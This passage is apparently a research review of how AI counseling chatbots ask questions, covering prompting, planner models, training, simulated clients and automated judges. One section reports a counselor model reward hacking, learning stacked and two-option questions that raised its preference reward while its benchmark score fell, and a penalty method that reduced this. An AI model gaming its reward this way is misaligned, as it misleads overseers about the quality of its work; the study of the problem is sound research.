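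The other study measured questioning but not symptoms. In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers*, Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) tested MIBot, a GPT-4o chatbot, on 106 paid volunteers who smoked and mostly doubted they could quit. During development, clinicians noticed that the chatbot made assumptions about how much a client smoked and moved to planning too soon. The team changed the prompt so that the chatbot let clients describe their own smoking and delayed planning until they were readier.

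Average confidence in quitting rose from 2.8 out of 10 before the conversation to 4.5 a week later. The sessions had 1.3 reflections per question, compared with 2.3 in the high-quality motivational interviewing videos that Chiu and colleagues also used and 0.7 in the low-quality ones. GPT-4o did the coding and agreed reasonably well with human coders.

The gain in confidence is hard to attribute to the chatbot, let alone to its questions. The team chose participants largely for their low confidence, and people selected for extreme scores tend to score closer to the average when asked again. The paper doesn't relate each smoker's gain to how the chatbot questioned them. Ali and colleagues published the transcripts together with the ratings, so others could check. They may not find much, because the ratio of reflections to questions barely varied between conversations (its standard deviation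 was 0.3, compared with 5.7 in the high-quality videos). Showing how questions affect clients would require a trial that deliberately varies them.

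## Experiments that try to make models ask better

A model that seldom asks questions may be unable to ask good ones, in which case more training might help. Or it may be able to but not do so unless told, in which case a few lines of instruction might be enough. Observing a model in its usual setup can't distinguish these cases, so researchers change the setup and measure the effect. They rewrite the prompt, add a second model that advises the first, or train the counseling model itself.

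Some results already described suggest that how models respond to clients depends partly on default behavior that can be changed. Adding one sentence to the prompt made GPT-4 ask far more about clients' experiences. In *When Less Is More*, an instruction got GPT-5.4 to give minimal responses, and in *Move by Move*, callable tools brought some models' moves closer to clinicians'. But those experiments mostly measured how often a model did something, and a counselor also has to judge when to do it.

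### Changing only the prompt

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning large language models for cognitive behavioral therapy*, changed only the instructions given to GPT-4. Their prompt, LLM4CBT, casts the model as a professional therapist, explains automatic thoughts (the quick, unexamined thoughts that CBT tries to identify), and tells it to reflect and normalize instead of offering solutions. It also describes the "downward arrow" technique, in which the therapist keeps asking what a thought would mean if it were true. A therapist might ask a client who cancels on friends, "Suppose they did find you dull. What would that say about you?"

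The team took 366 conversations between human therapists and clients, containing 7,669 therapist utterances. At each of these points, GPT-4 wrote one reply with a plain prompt and one with LLM4CBT. A model then sorted every GPT-4 reply and therapist utterance into five categories (question, reflection, solution, normalizing and psychoeducation) and 13 narrower types.

| Replies that match the human therapist's | Plain prompt | LLM4CBT |
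|---|---|---|
| Category | 16.2% | 43.4% |
| Type | 11.5% | 20.8% |

With the plain prompt, GPT-4 rarely asked questions and mostly told clients that their reactions were normal. With the LLM4CBT prompt, the same model asked questions in more than half of its replies, about as often as the human therapists did. GPT-4 was therefore able to ask questions but rarely did so by default.

The match rate is much weaker evidence about timing. By the study's counts, 51% of the human utterances were questions, so a program that always asked a question would have matched the category more often than LLM4CBT did. When matching specific types, a program that always asked about the client's experiences would have scored 37%, compared with LLM4CBT's 20.8%. Because of the cost of long inputs, Kim and colleagues showed the model only the client's latest utterance, so it had no access to the therapist's earlier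 questions.

In a second test, LLM4CBT and plain GPT-4 each held four-round conversations with simulated clients. When one client with post-traumatic stress was reluctant to talk, LLM4CBT answered "Whenever you are ready" and asked nothing further, while plain GPT-4 remarked that it was an AI and then asked another question. LLM4CBT held back even though its prompt was full of sample questions. A measure of timing should reward this behavior, though one published conversation can't show how reliably it occurs.

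### PsyAdvisor, a planner that suggests the next move

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PsyAdvisor*, added a small second model to advise the counseling model, which they left unchanged. They started with 3,865 Chinese counseling conversations from three existing collections and kept the 2,001 that had more than ten turns and included proactive questioning.

To build ProPsyC, Hu and colleagues labeled each counselor turn with one of twelve strategies and each client turn with one of ten reactions. GLM-4, a Chinese general-purpose model, helped with the labeling, and psychologists reviewed its work. Four strategies count as proactive: asking about thoughts and feelings, asking about facts, inviting the client to explore a new action, and inviting a new perspective. The eight passive ones include restatement, comfort and explanation. GLM-4 then wrote a rationale for every turn, explaining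 why the counselor chose the strategy or why the client reacted that way.

They used it to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to read a conversation and predict two things: the strategy for the next turn and the reason for it. The training minimizes one combined error:

total loss = strategy loss + λ × rationale loss

Here λ sets how much the rationale matters. In use, the planner reads the history and recommends a strategy, the counseling model writes a reply that follows it, and the client's answer goes back to the planner for the next turn. Any counseling model can use the planner without retraining.

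To test the planner, GPT-4o and GLM-4 played clients, and Hu and colleagues computed two new measures from the labeled conversations:

proactive questioning ratio = proactive strategies / all strategies

strategy fit ratio = strategies that drew a positive client reaction / all strategies

| Counseling model | Type | Proactive ratio, without → with planner | Fit ratio, without → with planner |
|---|---|---|---|
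| GPT-4o | Large general | 20.8% → 58.7% | 55.5% → 82.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Large general | 18.5% → 53.4% | 52.5% → 78.6% |
| GLM-4 | Large general | 15.0% → 48.3% | 50.0% → 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Small general | 14.1% → 47.5% | 50.5% → 70.6% |
| GLM4-9B | Small general | 12.0% → 42.4% | 38.5% → 68.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Small general | 13.6% → 40.0% | 35.9% → 60.3% |
| PsyChat | Counseling | 14.5% → 51.2% | 42.0% → 72.0% |
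| MeChat | Counseling | 23.3% → 55.5% | 60.3% → 78.8% |
| SoulChat2.0 | Counseling | 41.6% → 69.9% | 70.3% → 85.2% |

Every model's scores rose on both measures. The small general models had the lowest final scores, perhaps because they followed the advice less well. SoulChat2.0 was proactive in 41.6% of its turns before it received any advice, which is consistent with the question-heavy dialogues its developers produced.

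Three psychology graduate students also played clients and rated the replies, and a senior counselor settled disputes. With the planner, GPT-4o's score for strategy effectiveness rose from 1.31 to 1.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, and its score for timing and reasoning rose from 1.08 to 1.79. SoulChat2.0's scores on the same two measures rose from 1.44 to 1.88 and from 1.38 to 1.79. Professionalism, scored from 0 to 3, changed less (2.48 to 2.61 for GPT-4o). The students then worked as counselors themselves, and the senior counselor scored their effectiveness at 1.80 without the planner and 1.98 with it.

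### What PsyAdvisor's measures reward

The proactive ratio goes up whenever a model asks more, even when it shouldn't, so any increase counts as success. The planner also learned from conversations that Hu and colleagues had chosen because they contained proactive questioning, and 54% of the counselor turns in that data are proactive. Seven of the nine models ended within 12 percentage points of that figure, as one would expect if they had learned to copy the proportions of the data. Some of the proactive turns also aren't exploratory, since "inviting a new action" includes suggestions phrased as questions.

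The fit ratio is supposed to guard against badly timed questions, but it depends heavily on which client reactions count as positive. "Giving information" counts as positive and makes up 55% of all client reactions in ProPsyC. A client who answers a question is usually giving information, so nearly any question that gets an answer scores as well timed, and the two measures tend to rise together. "Self-criticism or hopelessness" and "expressing confusion" count as negative. If a counselor asks what cancelling on friends says about the client, and the client replies, "That I'm not worth the trouble," many CBT therapists would regard that as the most useful answer of the session, but the question would score as badly timed.

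A model, not a real client, produced the reaction to each of these questions, and rules sorted the reactions as positive or negative. Hu and colleagues had noticed that simulated clients disclose everything within a few turns and agree with whatever the counselor proposes, so they instructed theirs to be defensive and to disclose gradually. That makes the test harder, but the researchers still chose how the client would resist.

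After training, the planner agreed with experts 85% of the time on whether the next turn should be proactive or passive, up from 60%, but only 37% of the time on the exact strategy. Asking about thoughts and feelings is the most common strategy in ProPsyC, at 30% of turns, so a planner that always recommended it might have matched the experts' strategy almost as often. Hu and colleagues attribute part of the low agreement on strategy to the uneven mix of strategies and to disagreement among the counselors.

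The human ratings have two weaknesses. The raters knew whether the model had the planner, though not which model they were talking to. The effectiveness scale also changed between conditions. A 2 meant that the strategy succeeded when the model had no planner, but with the planner it meant that the model had followed the planner's advice and the client had engaged, so the planner-condition score partly measures whether the model followed the advice.

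Like the *PsyProbe* trial, the PsyAdvisor experiment has no condition in which GPT-4o is told to ask more questions, so it can't show how much the 2,001 annotated conversations add. Hu and colleagues concede that most large models will ask proactive questions if prompted suitably, and argue that the evaluation should focus on timing for that reason. But they compared PsyAdvisor with models that they had only told to act as counselors or had used as released, so GPT-4o's 20.8% reflects its default behavior rather than the limit of its ability.

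### Separating when to ask from what to ask

The developers of the Socratic Inquiry Framework, which *The Art of Socratic Inquiry* presents, object that PsyAdvisor learned from rationales that a model wrote after the counselor had already chosen the strategy. They want the plan to come first, and they split it in two. One classifier, Strategy Anchoring, chooses among ten strategies, such as question, reflection of feelings or suggestion, and so decides when to ask. A second, Template Retrieval, decides what to ask by choosing one of six categories:

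| Kind of question | When it applies | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The client uses absolutes such as "always" | "What would count as letting someone down?" |
| Counter-questioning | A belief looks distorted | "What have your friends done that shows they're tired of you?" |
| Maieutics | The client is unsure | "What else might explain it?" |
| Dialectics | The evidence conflicts | "You say they don't care, and that they keep inviting you. How do those fit?" |
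| Counterfactual | The client speaks in "if" statements | "If you did go, what would happen then?" |
| Other | None of the above | |

A third model, Qwen2.5-7B, receives both choices along with the conversation and writes the reply.

The developers trained that third model on Socratic-QA, a dataset they generated from existing Chinese emotional-support dialogues. At each point in a dialogue, a model used Socratic templates to write two candidate follow-up questions. An automatic scorer rated the candidates on seven weighted criteria, including guidance (20%), empathy (20%) and interrogative structure (15%), and kept the higher-scoring one. Filtering removed 75.7% of the candidates and left 17,981 training examples.

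The main measure, Proactive Questioning Ability, rates the extent to which a reply asks a directed question that serves the aims of CBT, with a maximum score of 1. Nine raters (eight graduate students and a senior counselor) also scored the conversations without knowing which models had the planner. The table covers full conversations.

| Model that writes the reply | Proactive score, without → with planner | Change in professionalism (0–3) | Change in authenticity (0–3) |
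|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 0.09 → 0.96 | +0.14 | +0.06 |
| ChatGLM 7B | 0.08 → 0.76 | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.53 → 0.91 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Framework's own model | 0.56 → 0.97 | +0.15 | +0.13 |
| SoulChat | 0.08 → 0.16 | +0.24 | 0.00 |
| CBT-LLM | 0.13 → 0.14 | +0.08 | +0.01 |

Qwen2 went from almost never asking proactively to almost always doing so, but the blinded raters barely noticed a difference in quality. SoulChat's questioning hardly changed, yet it gained the most on professionalism. The proactive score and the raters' judgments seem only weakly related. The developers suspect that the counseling models gained less because the planner's advice conflicted with behavior learned in training.

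A proactive score of 0.97 also casts doubt on the "when" half of the design, because a system that decides when to ask should sometimes decide not to. In one published conversation, with a client who struggles to refuse work from older colleagues, the planner recommends providing information in the first turn and restating in the third, but the model asks a question in every turn. Socratic-QA is probably the cause, because it consists of questions and so trained the model to ask one in every reply. Removing Strategy Anchoring lowered the proactive score only from 0.97 to 0.94. In *PsyProbe*, by contrast, a critic can delete a question before the client sees it.

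Strategy Anchoring picked the labeled strategy 72% of the time, but always choosing "question" would do nearly as well, because 65% of counselor turns in its training collection, Psy-Insight, are questions. Hu and colleagues, who also used Psy-Insight, say its conversations come from blogs and books. A planner trained on them may learn how therapy is presented by writers, who use questions to move the text along, more than how therapists conduct it.

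The framework's text-similarity scores are even less informative. The reference replies came from the same template method as the training data, so a templated question will resemble them. DeepSeek V3's word overlap with the references nearly doubled when it had the planner and saw only the client's latest message. This shows that it had adopted the references' format, but doesn't show whether a client would have found the question useful.

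*PSY-STEP* (2026) instead tries to build the timing into its training dialogues. Its developers generate them from a therapeutic plan and an ordered list of counselor actions. Guided questions first draw out the client's automatic thoughts, and a second stage works on changing them. The model writing the dialogue moves to the next action only when it has met the current objective, and it probes again if the client's answer lacks detail. This at least gives it a reason to stop asking, which Socratic-QA lacks.

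### Where the correction is fewer questions

Whether a model should ask more or fewer questions depends on the therapy. Motivational interviewing, for example, favors reflections over questions. Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) found in *MIThinker* that GPT-4o, given a prompt describing motivational interviewing, made 0.28 reflections per question. Human counselors made 1.28 in high-quality demonstration sessions and 0.34 in low-quality sessions.

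Yang and colleagues also built a planner. They had GPT-4o read real sessions and infer the thoughts that might have led to each counselor's reply, about what the client believes, wants, intends and feels, how much the client trusts the counselor, and which technique fits. They then trained a small Llama model to produce such thoughts before each turn, and GPT-4o used them to write the reply.

| Counselor | Reflections per question | Questions that are open | Reflections that are complex |
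|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 0.28 | 92% | 19% |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 0.30 | 95% | 31% |
| GPT-4o, told to name a strategy first | 0.32 | 96% | 75% |
| GPT-4o with the trained planner | 1.17 | 72% | 63% |
| Human counselors, high-quality sessions | 1.28 | 52% | 51% |

Asking GPT-4o to think first made its reflections richer but barely changed its ratio of reflections to questions, while the trained planner quadrupled that ratio. This is some evidence that a model's questioning habits can persist despite general instructions to plan. A prompt that named the target ratio would have been a fairer comparison, because models follow specific requests closely. The planner was also trained on 90 high-quality sessions from the same collection, so its closeness to the human figures may again be imitation.

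Yang and colleagues measured whether simulated clients became motivated to change, as well as style. The share who did rose from 31.5% with the prompt alone to 46.8% with the planner. If that result carries over to people, asking less and reflecting more helps, at least in a method built on reflection.

### Training the counselor itself

In an early training experiment, *WundtGPT*, Ren, He and colleagues (2024) reported that proactive questioning and empathy can conflict. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on Chinese dialogues that simulate a doctor's interview for depression. The model learned to ask about sleep, appetite, concentration and how long the trouble had lasted, and to end with a summary for a psychologist. They then trained it further for empathy, using replies labeled as empathetic or not.

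After that second stage, the model asked fewer questions and gave fewer summaries. Ren and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a student who is miserable about an unfinished paper. Under one setting of the empathy training, the model says that many students feel this way, advises relaxing first, and closes with "The world and I love you." Under another, which the team chose, it asks how long the student has felt like this, then about concentration, eating and sleeping.

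The conflict is real in that model, but it may come more from the training data than from empathy itself. The empathy examples came from a collection of single written answers to people's problems. The published example, labeled "empathetic", comforts and advises at length without asking anything. A model that learns empathy from such answers also learns to reply without asking questions. The conflict isn't inevitable, since reinforcement learning in the PsychePass study improved empathy and Progression together. Four psychologists rated Ren and colleagues' final model higher on proactivity than GPT-4o in all six test scenarios, averaging about 4.5 to 3.2, but they didn't rate empathy, so the study didn't measure the conflict.

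In a larger experiment from Sword Health, the raters did like questions, but training a counselor on their preferences eventually lowered its score on MindEval, the company's own benchmark. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a reward model on clinical psychologists' preferences between replies, then trained the counselor, a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, to score well on it. The reward kept rising, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37.

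The counselor had learned habits that the reward model scored too highly. It stacked several questions into one, ended replies with a question that offered the client two options, and began about 60% of its replies with "Okay". By the end, over 90% of its replies showed at least one of the 20 patterns the team identified. A question with two options can help once, when a client is stuck for words, but repeated use confines the client to the counselor's guesses.

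This result complicates the inference that training on comparisons of single replies teaches models to answer when they should ask. When psychologists made the comparisons, training encouraged questions but made them formulaic. A reply with three questions may look thorough to someone judging only that reply, but the client has to answer them all.

Baldo and colleagues reduced the problem with penalties that change during training. Every five steps, a second language model reads a sample of replies, looks for suspicious patterns among those that the reward favors, and writes a rule against one of them. The counselor's reward becomes

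reward = preference score − λ × number of penalties triggered

where λ is 0.5. With this method, MindEval peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. Two other remedies failed. Retraining the reward model on about 15,000 new pairs that marked the bad habits as worse only led the counselor to find different ones. Training on conversations of up to four counselor turns with a simulated client didn't help either, and stacked questions and questions with options appeared again. In that version the reward was still the average of scores for single replies, so the counselor earned nothing extra for a question whose value emerged later.

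*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), on general conversation instead of counseling, describes a reward based on what a question uncovers. Each question earns credit for the new pieces of information it brings out, up to a cap, plus an estimate of how well the conversation can go from there:

reward for a question = value of the state it leads to + α × min(new pieces of information, cap)

A question that brings out no new information gets the average value of the available next steps, minus a penalty for the wasted turn. This reward favors a well-chosen first question over a series of polite ones and discourages asking for its own sake. It would suit an intake interview, where developers can list the facts in advance. It would suit a conversation about grief much less well, because the client may have already told the counselor all the facts, and a question may matter for what the client feels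 while answering.

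## Studies of the simulated clients and automated judges

Most benchmark scores and training rewards for questioning depend on language models to play the client, judge the session, or both. If the simulated client reveals everything at the first prompt, a clumsy interviewer looks skilled. *When Less Is More* found that a judge whose rubric rewards thoroughness gives low scores to a counselor who rightly says only "mm-hm". A few research teams have tested these simulated clients and judges directly.

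### Simulated clients and human role-players

Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026) collected German text chats from counseling students for *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training*. A fellow student played the client in 64 chats, and Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, played the client in 74 others, using the same case studies. A trained classifier labeled each sentence by its function.

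| Share of the speaker's sentences | Human role-player as client | Simulated client |
|---|---|---|
| Client explores or clarifies the problem | 59.1% | 45.5% |
| Client talks about help and solutions | 10.7% | 17.6% |
| Counselor clarifies or reflects facts | 26.1% | 36.4% |
| Counselor steers and structures the chat | 23.2% | 12.2% |
| Counselor offers help and solutions | 17.6% | 18.6% |

The simulated clients readily disclosed the problems written into their prompts and moved on to solutions, while the human role-players spent longer working out what was wrong. The counselors' work on facts peaked 10% to 20% of the way through chats with simulated clients and then declined, but it stayed fairly steady with human role-players. The counselors also asked the human role-players more detailed follow-up questions, such as "What was it like when you weren't arguing so often?"

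Simulated clients that disclose this readily make questioning look easier than it is. If a counselor asks what happens in the hour before a client cancels on friends, a real person might say, "Nothing, I just get tired." The counselor then has to decide whether to ask again, wait, or return to it later. A simulated client might answer that they have dreaded being judged ever since an argument at a birthday dinner. Almost any relevant question would have produced that answer, so a recovery score would reflect the client's openness rather than the interviewer's skill. Good and bad interviewers would also score alike, because both would learn nearly everything.

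The comparison has several weaknesses. The human clients were students playing a part, and the simulated client was an old model. Some of the gap in steering probably comes from the software, since the steering category includes remarks about the time limit and taking turns to type, which a program that waits for its turn doesn't need. The category for facts includes both questions and reflections, so the study can't provide a question rate.

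Developers of newer simulators report the same problem. *PatientAct* (Sabour, NG et al., 2026) says that current simulated clients disclose too readily, accept new interpretations without resistance and resolve their core issues in one session. *Can You Share Your Story?* (Kim, Yoo et al., 2025) points out that a simulated client who states their inner thoughts clearly can't be used to test whether a model can uncover unexpressed thoughts.

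### Clients who hold back

One remedy is to make disclosure depend on what the counselor does. In PatientAct, each item in the client's memory has a trust threshold, so the client mentions symptoms early but doesn't share formative memories until a working relationship has developed.

*Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such rules change the results. Its simulator, Evoke-Sim, covers evoking, the part of motivational interviewing in which the counselor brings out the client's mixed feelings about a change and then the client's own reasons for making it. Its 83 client profiles come from transcripts of real smokers who had talked with MIBot, the chatbot that Ali and colleagues tested.

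The model playing the client starts with only the smoker's background. It doesn't have the smoker's reasons for quitting, reasons against quitting or the steps the smoker might take, so it can't reveal them too early. A separate program gives it at most one of these items per turn, and only if the counselor has asked about that kind of item. If the counselor asks about three or more kinds at once, the program gives it nothing. If the counselor argues or confronts, the client refuses to answer or defends smoking.

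The conversation has to pass through three stages in order: mixed feelings, reasons for change, and next steps. The client ends the conversation if the counselor hasn't drawn out at least one reason for quitting and one against within ten client turns, or if the counselor keeps pressing for a commitment too early.

Zhu and colleagues tested three counselors with Evoke-Sim and with an ordinary simulated client that had the full profile from the start. MINA was instructed to be persuasive and confrontational, the opposite of motivational interviewing. MIBot used motivational interviewing, and MI-Evoke was a version of MIBot built for this task. GPT-5.2 played every counselor and every client. A session counted as successful if the client committed to change after discussing next steps.

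| Counselor | Success, ordinary client | Success, Evoke-Sim | Reflections per question, Evoke-Sim |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINA | 89% | 0% | 0.17 |
| MIBot | 94% | 23% | 0.90 |
| MI-Evoke | 100% | 99% | 0.63 |

With the ordinary simulated client, a counselor told to confront people succeeded almost as often as one trained in the method's principles, but Evoke-Sim clearly distinguished the two counselors.

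It also showed that MIBot's sessions had gone wrong because MIBot brought out 90% of the clients' reasons against quitting but only 32% of their reasons for it. Clients answered its questions, but mostly with reasons they couldn't stop. MI-Evoke brought out about half of each and nearly always reached the goal, even though it made fewer reflections per question than MIBot. The reflection-to-question ratio would therefore have ranked the two counselors in the wrong order on this task.

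MI-Evoke's 99% should be heavily discounted because it received the same signals about the client's state that the simulator used to control the conversation. These signals showed when the client was ready, which no counselor knows for certain with a real client. MINA's failure was also partly built in, since the rules penalize exactly what MINA was instructed to do. The gap between MINA and MIBot therefore shows that the simulator enforces the theory of motivational interviewing. Showing that the ranking holds outside the simulation would require data from human counselors of known skill or outcomes from real smokers.

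Zhu and colleagues compared the simulated clients' disclosure with the real transcripts. The ordinary client disclosed as much as 20% of the hidden items in its first few turns, far faster than the smokers had. Evoke-Sim's clients disclosed more slowly, but a model judge still found a made-up fact in 47% of their turns, compared with 55% for the ordinary client and 7% for the real smokers. The smokers' figure is low partly because the profiles came from their own words. Even so, a counselor who follows up on what an Evoke-Sim client has said will often be exploring something that isn't in the profile, and will get no credit for it on information recovery.

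### When a question avoids the problem

Besides withholding facts, real clients argue, change the subject and reject the counselor's suggestions. Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observed in *When Clients Stop Following* that simulated clients tend to stop resisting after a few turns and go along with whatever the counselor says, which looks like progress.

The simulated client CARS has a cognitive conceptualization diagram, a CBT chart that links a person's core beliefs to their automatic thoughts, feelings and behavior. At each turn, the model checks whether the counselor has touched on one of these beliefs and confirmed what the client expected. If so, the client becomes defensive or evasive, as may happen when a client who believes that people only pretend to care hears a stock expression of sympathy as proof. Otherwise it cooperates, and its mood depends partly on the style of counseling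 it prefers.

Four CBT experts rated 120 dialogues with CARS. Their average score for how well the client's behavior matched the intended kind of resistance ranged from 3.4 to 4.1 out of 5, depending on which model played the client. Simulated clients can seem plausible to experts without resisting when a real person would. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) describes a more direct test of timing, which replays the counselor's turns from existing dialogues and scores whether the simulated client resists at the right points.

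Qin and colleagues had 19 counselor models talk with cooperative clients and with 30 CARS clients. DeepSeek V3.2 scored the sessions on PsychEval's measures, including its CBT scale. The last column shows the share of the CARS clients' turns that were openly resistant.

| Counselor | Type | CBT scale, cooperative clients | CBT scale, CARS clients | Resistant turns, CARS clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
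| GPT-5.4 | General | 8.52 | 9.33 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 | General | 7.62 | 8.60 | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | General | 7.13 | 8.33 | 43% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | General | 7.44 | 7.86 | 52% |
| SoulChat2.0 | Counseling | 7.06 | 5.39 | 23% |
| PsyAdvisor | Counseling | 4.53 | 4.22 | 38% |
| CPsyCounX | Counseling | 4.25 | 3.23 | 55% |
| STREAMS-RG | The team's own | 9.75 | 8.94 | 19% |

All four general models scored higher on the CBT scale when the client resisted, while ten of the eleven counseling models scored lower. Qin and colleagues found that the general models responded to resistance by shifting heavily toward psychoeducation and questions about the client's experience, and avoided dealing with the resistance itself. Qin and colleagues conclude that the general models' higher scores reflect avoidance rather than skill.

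A model may ask many questions instead of responding to what the client says. Suppose a client says, "You're only being nice because you have to." The reply "What else has been on your mind this week?" is an open question that invites disclosure, and coders would probably label it an inquiry, but it ignores the complaint. "Is that how I'm coming across?" is a closed question that addresses the complaint, yet it would score lower than the first reply on most question counts.

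The shift toward safe moves is plausible, but the evidence that it amounts to avoidance is weaker than Qin and colleagues suggest. They report that clients cooperated in more than 70% of turns with the general models, which doesn't fit the 43% and 52% of resistant turns they give for DeepSeek and MiniMax. With Gemini, the CARS clients resisted less than the cooperative clients had (8% of turns against 11%), so those sessions hardly tested resistance. GPT-5.4 met resistance in 26% of turns and STREAMS-RL, one of the team's own systems, in 23%. Qin and colleagues interpret the first figure as avoidance and the second as balance, but the resistance rate alone isn't enough to distinguish a counselor who avoids conflict from one who resolves it.

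The team also proposed a formula to measure whether a counselor adapts to the client:

score = Σ wₜ × pmi(client turn t, next counselor reply) / Σ wₜ, where wₜ = −log₂ p(client turn t)

Here pmi, pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often a type of reply follows a type of client turn than it would by chance. The weight wₜ makes unusual client turns count for more. If 80% of client turns are cooperative and 5% are denials, a cooperative turn has a weight of 0.32 and a denial 4.32, so the reply to one denial counts about as much as the replies to 13 cooperative turns. GPT-5.4 had the highest score with resistant clients, 1.15, ahead of STREAMS-RL at 0.79. Qin and colleagues say this is because GPT-5.4 adapted to defuse resistance instead of working with it. The score can therefore show that a model reacts to unusual client turns, but not whether it reacts well.

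Four CBT practitioners rated two counseling models and the team's own four systems, but no general model working alone, so their ratings can't confirm that the automated judges overrate general models. The system they rated highest, STREAMS-RG, uses a trained planner to choose the strategy and GPT-5.4 to write the reply. DeepSeek V3.2 also served as client, judge and one of the counselors.

### Experts and model judges

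*StoryMI* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with human experts on motivational interviewing dialogues. GPT-5-nano and five open models wrote the dialogues, playing both the therapist and the client. Two experts with backgrounds in clinical psychology rated 120 of the dialogues from 1 to 5 on six qualities, and GPT-5-nano and GLM-5 rated them using the same rubric.

| Quality | Correlation of GPT-5-nano with experts | Correlation of GLM-5 with experts |
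|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Depth | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Adherence to motivational interviewing | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Empathy | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Model judges were moderately good at recognizing whether a conversation made progress but poor at recognizing whether the therapist followed the method, even though the two experts agreed well on the latter (κ = 0.79). The empathy figures are harder to interpret because the judges gave GPT-5-nano's dialogues averages of 4.90 and 4.98 out of 5, and scores that vary so little can't correlate strongly with other ratings.

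The experts gave their highest empathy ratings, 4.97 and 4.95, to dialogues by Llama 3.1 and Phi-4, in which more than 90% of the therapist's questions were open. Models that mostly asked closed questions got lower ratings. Meng and colleagues conclude that open questions show genuine interest, and that human raters seem to notice this more readily than model judges do.

That conclusion rests on six models, which differ in more than their questions. Llama 3.1 also made only 0.1 reflections per question and Phi-4 made 0.5, far below the ratio of 2 that the method's coding manuals recommend. The experts therefore gave their highest empathy ratings to models that asked questions almost continuously. In some research on human therapy, by contrast, clients who were asked more questions saw the therapist as less empathic. The difference may come from who is judging, since a reader can see interest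 in a string of open questions that would tire the person answering them.

The judge's age and the rubric's wording also affect scores. *CARE-MH* reruns three benchmarks of single replies under controlled settings. When newer models replaced retired judges and scored the same replies, nearly all the scores fell, with the largest drops in empathy and active listening. Systems tested in 2024 and 2026 can therefore differ in score without differing in quality. Two current judges can also score the same model at very different levels. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave one weak model 4.40 out of 10 for overall quality, while Llama 3.3 gave it 7.61.

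Rankings were much more stable than scores. On empathy, nearly every judge ranked the same four sources in the same order, with the human therapists last. Rankings changed more when benchmarks defined similar qualities differently. One model came fifth on "specificity", second on "relevance" and third on "active listening". To address this, CARE-MH proposes a shared set of 17 metrics with fixed definitions and prompts. This would make benchmarks easier to compare, but none of the 17 measures questioning. One measures guidance and next steps, so a reply that only asks a question would still lose points.

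### The case for simulation

Developers have good reasons to use simulated clients. Testing on real clients is risky, and actors are expensive and vary between performances. Actors who imitate symptoms for long periods can also become distressed, as Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation*. Evoke-Sim's experiment used 498 conversations with 83 simulated clients, and the developers of another counselor could test it on the same clients.

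Some evidence also suggests that the simulations work. In ClientCAST, a method from Wang, Xiao and colleagues, a simulated client fills in questionnaires about the session, and the answers distinguished good human counseling sessions from poor ones. In CARE-Bench, human evaluators found that clients guided by psychologists' principles were more realistic. Model judges may also favor their own output less than critics fear, since GPT-5-nano gave its own StoryMI dialogues lower scores than GLM-5 gave them on five of the six qualities.

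This evidence supports using simulation to screen out bad counselor models more than to rank good ones. PsychePass's judge agreed closely with counselors when two models clearly differed, but much less when both were strong. ClientCAST's simulated clients reproduced their assigned problems well but were less faithful to personality, and resistance toward the therapist was among the traits they reproduced least consistently. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) describes the same weakness in simulated clients that run without constraints. Simulated clients are therefore less reliable when an interviewer needs skill to get a fact from them than when the interviewer only has to ask.

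### What to check before trusting a questioning score

A reader can learn a good deal about a questioning score from a few details of how the researchers obtained it.

- Did a deliberately bad counselor fail? A confrontational prompt like MINA's works for this, and so does a program that answers everything with "Tell me more about that." If either comes close to the best model, the test is too easy.
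- How much does the client reveal in the first few turns, and how often does it invent facts? Both figures mean more alongside the same figures for real people.
- Did one model play more than one role? Researchers should repeat at least part of the test with a different client and judge, as the DIPSY team did.
- Did humans take the test with the same clients, time limit and medium? MindEval's scores are hard to interpret because none did.
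- Did experts check the judge on questioning in particular? An average over six qualities can hide one on which the judge is no better than chance, and agreement should also hold between models of similar strength.
- Can asking a question ever lower the score? A sound test includes moments when the counselor should stay quiet, reflect or answer, along with a plain definition of what counts as a question and whether the unit is a turn or a sentence.
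- Does the score cover what the counselor did with the answer? Credit for raising self-harm means little if the interviewer then changes the subject, as GPT-4o often did in the Johns Hopkins pilot.
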